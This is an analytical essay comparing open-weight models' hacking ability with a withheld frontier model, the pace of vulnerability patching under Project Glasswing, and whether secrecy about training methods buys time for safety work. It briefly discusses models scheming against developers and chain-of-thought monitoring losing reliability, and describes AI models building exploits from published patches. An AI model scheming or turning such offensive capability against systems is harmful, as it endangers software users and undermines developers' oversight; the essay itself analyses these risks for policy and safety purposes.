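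On the other test, the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a long attack lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

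| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI, the American testing body, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, although GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of a model from December 2025. Lyptus Research measured how long a task each model could handle, based on the time a human would need to do it. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of 5.7 months means open models can handle tasks about half as long.

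The same research shows how much an attacker can gain by spending more. With 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1, The Decoder reports. On the trend since 2024, that is worth

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

which is longer than any current estimate of the lag. Open-weight models are also cheap. By AISI's estimate, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with V4 Pro. More tokens don't always help, though, as GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps despite its budget of 100 million.

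### Has an open-weight model reached the April level?

AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict this. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched all came out before Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest improvements AISI had seen.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, came closest in a direct comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, compared with three successes for the April version of Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, Kimi K3 would get at most one of those four successes by chance about 29% of the time. Its average of 17 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview, is stronger evidence that it fell short.

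A lower success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, however, each failure could alert the defenders. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The strongest American models in July did so in 20 tasks on average, but they may not have included Mythos Preview as it was in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the weakness, because Anthropic blocks the hacking answers that a distiller would need.

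A developer can also train for hacking directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners got access. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, about level with the 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was well behind, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test, so unless the set-ups differed greatly, Z.ai more than doubled its score in two months.

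In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that covers only cyber skills. Whether that matches Mythos Preview depends on the date from which the lag is counted back. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Counting from the date Epoch AI published the figure gives March or April, which would make the two models roughly level.

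A later test found a narrow gap but did not include Mythos Preview. The testing company Vals set models to work on simulated company networks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model. (The figures come from The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report.)

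On this evidence, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted more than three months. If GLM-5.3 was the first to match it, the lead ended after a little under five months, when GLM-5.3's weights were due to be released. Otherwise the lead lasted longer, but nobody has established by how much.

By December the leading closed models were far more capable than Mythos Preview had been in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on the 32-step attack in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router gave the two successful models a better starting position than AISI intended and that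 no security team responded to their attacks. Even so, an open-weight model that had only just matched the April version of Mythos Preview would have been well behind the leading closed models.

### What defenders found and fixed

Within about a month, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

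The withheld model deserves only part of the credit. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits the company's improved techniques for directing AI models. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which they could do quickly because they were fixing their own code.

Open-source software took much longer. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported these figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

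| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking them first, because maintainers asked it to. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to verify each one, report it and write a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

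Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust numbers it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's experience counts against that, since it found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in one Firefox version with Mythos Preview as in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, although Mozilla's techniques had improved in between.

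Nearly five months after the launch, about when GLM-5.3's weights were due, Anthropic had still reported few of its findings to maintainers, and fewer had been fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public record of its findings. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities and had reported about a tenth of them to maintainers. The record listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, which may explain some of the difference.

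Even with 421 fixes, maintainers have fixed fewer than 100 flaws a month, and at that pace they would need more than 20 years to get through the whole list. But many findings are less urgent than they first appear. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Someone had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so others were finding some of the same flaws independently.

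### Did the fixes arrive in time?

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model *L* days after the announcement, then

last useful day to report a flaw = L − (days to patch + days to install)

Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That figure is probably too low, because on 22 May most of the reported flaws still had no patch and the slowest cases could not yet be in the average. By convention, researchers publish the details of an unpatched flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Taking 45 days as the installation time gives

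| Time until attackers have an equal model | Patch takes 14 days | Patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Day 63 | Too late from the start |
| 7 months | Day 154 | Day 78 |

Around day 145, Anthropic still had about 90% of its findings left to report, and nearly all of those would miss even the latest date in the table. The interval was long enough for a company like Mozilla, which checks, fixes and distributes its own software, but not for most of the open-source flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay would allow enough time to produce an average patch, but none to install it.

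Neither Anthropic nor Garrity counts how many computers have installed the fixes. The wait before installation is dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Until users receive the update, an attacker can therefore use an open-weight model to exploit flaws that the model might never have found by itself.

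## Whether a delay of months is long enough to matter for safety

A lead of a few months gives an AI developer time to test a model and improve its security. Estimates of the extra time needed to make much more capable AI safe range from six months to many years, and secrecy about training methods supplies only part of a lead. Secrecy could contribute more once AI does most of the research, because each month of lead would then contain more progress. But the leader would still have to slow down to use its lead, and outside researchers would know less about how it trains its models.

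### How much time safety work needs

Securing a single model takes weeks or months. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

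Preparing defences takes longer, because many other people have to act. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) suggest treating the months between a model's completion and its release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use the model during that time to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. With Claude Mythos Preview, the interval was long enough for Mozilla but not for most open-source software.

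Alignment research may need longer still. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines whoever is ahead spending six extra months on it during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He thinks a lead of one to two years would allow this, but a lead of one to two months would not.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, as today's models can, so researchers had little to study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time, including more testing, more careful operations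 and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries probably have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He does not say how long negotiations would take.

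All these figures are judgements, since nobody has yet aligned the kind of system they concern. They also refer to different goals. Amodei's year or two would make disaster less likely, while Lifland wants developers to know with high confidence how to build such systems safely. He doubts they will know this within a year or two, even with AI helping on the research.

### Turning a lead into time

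Amodei's extra year or two would come before anyone builds a dangerous model. Keeping a training method secret slows followers but not the leader, so it postpones the first dangerous model only if the leader chooses to slow down.

Suppose that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four months, and that the leader's model can handle 16-hour tasks. A follower four months behind can handle 8-hour tasks. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower catches up in four months. If the leader instead slows to half the follower's pace, the lead lasts eight months, but the leader's models keep improving during that time.

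If withholding methods accounts for six weeks of the four months, a leader that had published everything could stop for only two and a half months. Six weeks is about as long as Anthropic's delay to pretraining, so even a short delay from secrecy can allow time for some safety work.

How long a company can stop also depends on its nearest rival. In his second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that stopped alone would therefore rarely have more than a few months before another overtook it. If the American companies agreed to slow down together, they could use their whole lead over China, which could gain more time than any one company's secrecy. Amodei warns, however, that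 some forms of such an agreement would be legally difficult without government support.

Anthropic has given one indication of how much caution can reduce a developer's lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, and it could still do research while it withheld the model from most customers.

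A leading developer can also delay its work by weeks and hardly slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it did so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, according to the group's model. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these are medians with wide uncertainty.

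Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach an extreme level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and research could continue with the previous model during each one.

Outsiders also can't check whether a leader has slowed down if it keeps its plans private. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but its length is harder to verify.

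### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner thinks that well-guarded methods could keep the leading developer years ahead. He argued in 2024 that protecting methods was even more urgent than protecting weights, because GPT-4's weights would have been of limited use to a thief, while AI companies were already working on the methods that would produce much more capable AI.

He starts from a trend in which better methods make compute about three times as effective each year. Developers used to publish those methods, which let others keep up. By 2024 the leading companies were making nearly all the advances and had stopped publishing them. He therefore expected the gap to widen until their secrets gave them the same advantage as 10 to 100 times more compute, which is two to four years of progress on his trend. He also expected companies to run short of text for training. More compute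 would then achieve little without new methods, such as reinforcement learning, and a country that lacked them would be unable to make much progress.

Situational Awareness compares protecting training methods with export controls. The United States accepts large costs to make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, and a leaked method that triples efficiency would cancel the effect. Aschenbrenner would therefore accept security measures that slowed American research by 10%. A single company that adopted them might lose customers to a less careful rival, but he thinks the country would be better off with slightly slower progress that it kept to itself.

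Buck and Anders, by contrast, doubt that the companies have much "secret sauce". They point out that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. They acknowledge that distillation weakens this evidence.

The secrets may also be worth less to followers because, according to Epoch AI, some methods, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain less from such a method than the leader did, even with complete instructions.

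Reasoning models are the best test so far, because reinforcement learning was among the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. OpenAI withheld its method, but four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek published one that worked. Aschenbrenner had predicted that China would get such breakthroughs through leaks within one to two years. But DeepSeek's earlier research, its failed experiments and OpenAI's announcement can explain its success without a leak, and better security would not have prevented any of the three. Security alone cannot produce the multi-year lead Aschenbrenner hoped for if rivals can find the methods themselves.

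### When AI speeds up the leader's research

His argument could get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Buck and Anders think insiders' information advantage could grow much larger near an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI expects that companies with more compute could pull further ahead by running more AIs as researchers.

In the earlier example, the leader's model handles 16-hour tasks and the follower's handles 8-hour tasks. If AI then doubles the speed of the leader's research for four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in eight months at the old pace. That is two doublings, which bring its model to 64-hour tasks. The follower makes one doubling in the same four months and reaches 16-hour tasks.

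The follower is now where the leader was four months ago, so its lag on the calendar is still four months. But at its own pace it needs eight months to reach 64 hours, so the leader can stop for twice as long. The table shows how this depends on what the follower does:

| What happens in the four months | Leader | Follower | How long the leader can then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 32 hours | 16 hours | 4 months |
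| Only the leader doubles its pace | 64 hours | 16 hours | 8 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace, but the follower learns how when the leader stops | 64 hours | 16 hours | 4 months |
| Both double their pace | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 months |

In this example, keeping the follower from learning how to speed up its research gains the leader four months. An ordinary training method improves the follower's next model, while a method for faster research also speeds up its work on every later model. But if both companies speed up at once, the leader has less time than before.

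METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that research has begun to accelerate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (figures from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

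If a follower stayed at the old pace, four months at 1.9 times that pace would turn a four-month lead into one of 7.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6 to 11 months. METR warns that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### What would undo the longer lead

Rivals may speed up too. Amodei writes that AI is starting to help build its successors across the industry, so the last row of the table may best describe the leading American companies. The second row is more plausible for followers that are short of compute, because they can't run as many AI researchers.

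The leader could also lose its advantage by selling the model that speeds up its research. Followers could then use the model in their own research and distil it. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were still unreleased. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep such models to themselves more often as the models get better at research. This would protect the lead but make it harder for outsiders to see how capable AI has become.

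Theft of the model would be worse for the leading developer than theft of the method. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China, even if it had been far behind, steals the weights of a system that can do AI research and puts it to work. The leading developer would then lose its lead without anyone learning how it had trained the model. As a sign that such theft is possible, Delaney and Acharya cite a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models.

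Faster research also doesn't give institutions more time. In the second row of the table, the calendar lag is still four months, but the leader's models improve twice as much. Unless the leader stops, legislators and people who install software updates have the same four months to prepare for that larger change. Safety researchers would gain from the speed-up only if AI helped with their work as much as with capability research. METR's measure covers well-specified tasks, and much safety research isn't well specified.

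The leader would also have a stronger reason not to stop, because each additional month of faster research would add to its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field".

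### What outside researchers lose

Buck and Anders think the most important thing insiders know is how companies train current models to be aligned and what problems they run into. The public knows little about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Outsiders need these details to judge whether a model might scheme, meaning pretend to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

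Buck also wishes he knew more about how companies train reasoning models. If training a model's final answers also changes the chain of thought behind them, the chain becomes a less reliable warning of bad intentions. He estimates that insiders are currently about 2.5 months ahead, and he warns that once progress accelerates, being even two months behind could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

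METR's study of Anthropic shows how secrecy can limit research even when a company cooperates. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because publishing it might have accelerated other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it concedes that readers must still rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

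Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would have been commercially damaging and would have risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement). Rivals still learned from the report that Anthropic had sped up, so the redactions kept only the explanation from them. Outsiders can't tell how much the explanation would have helped rivals, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

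The redactions also affect forecasts. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Part of the acceleration was visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. Governments that rely on outside experts may therefore prepare too late.

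A simple model can weigh this loss against the time secrecy gains. Suppose that safety researchers have *T* months before a follower builds a dangerous model, and that secrecy adds *d* months but cuts their output by a fraction *c*. They accomplish more under secrecy only if

(1 − c) × (T + d) > T, or c < d / (T + d)

If secrecy adds two months to 20, it helps only if output falls by less than 9%. If it adds two months to four, it helps as long as output falls by less than 33%. Withholding a method is therefore easier to justify shortly before followers reach a dangerous capability than years in advance. (If the leader's own model is the danger and the leader does not slow down, the extra two months are no help.)

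### Publishing safety methods without capability methods

Anthropic's strategy depends partly on sharing safety work. Amodei writes in his second essay that other companies can adopt technical safety methods once Anthropic has published them. Publishing these methods is useful even if withholding training methods gains little time, because a developer that soon catches up is less dangerous if it has good safeguards.

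A company can publish some safety knowledge, such as test results, descriptions of incidents and ways to detect misuse, without explaining how to build a better model. OpenAI explained why it did not train o1's chain of thought to be presentable, but it did not publish the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Buck ranks technical details of that kind as the least valuable for safety research.

Safety and capability are harder to separate in methods that shape behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful to customers. If a company mixes safety training with capability training, a full account of its safety training also reveals part of its capability training. The details Buck most wants are often about this kind of mixed training.

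A company can show details of its training methods to evaluators without publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are getting less access in practice, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

Sharing a secret method with evaluators need not add much risk of a leak. In the earlier example of leaks, a secret shared by 100 people lasts about 19 months on average. Adding ten evaluators who are each just as likely to leak it reduces that to about 18 months. The example leaves out the chance that evaluators later join a rival and use what they have learned.

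Evaluators can check a company's claims, but other researchers can't build on evidence they never see. California's SB 53 has a similar limitation, because the reports it requires from companies every three months on the risks of models they use internally go to a state emergency office. A company could publish the withheld details once its rivals had found them, without losing much of its lead. But Buck and Anders warn that during an intelligence explosion, public input might come only after the company had made irreversible decisions.
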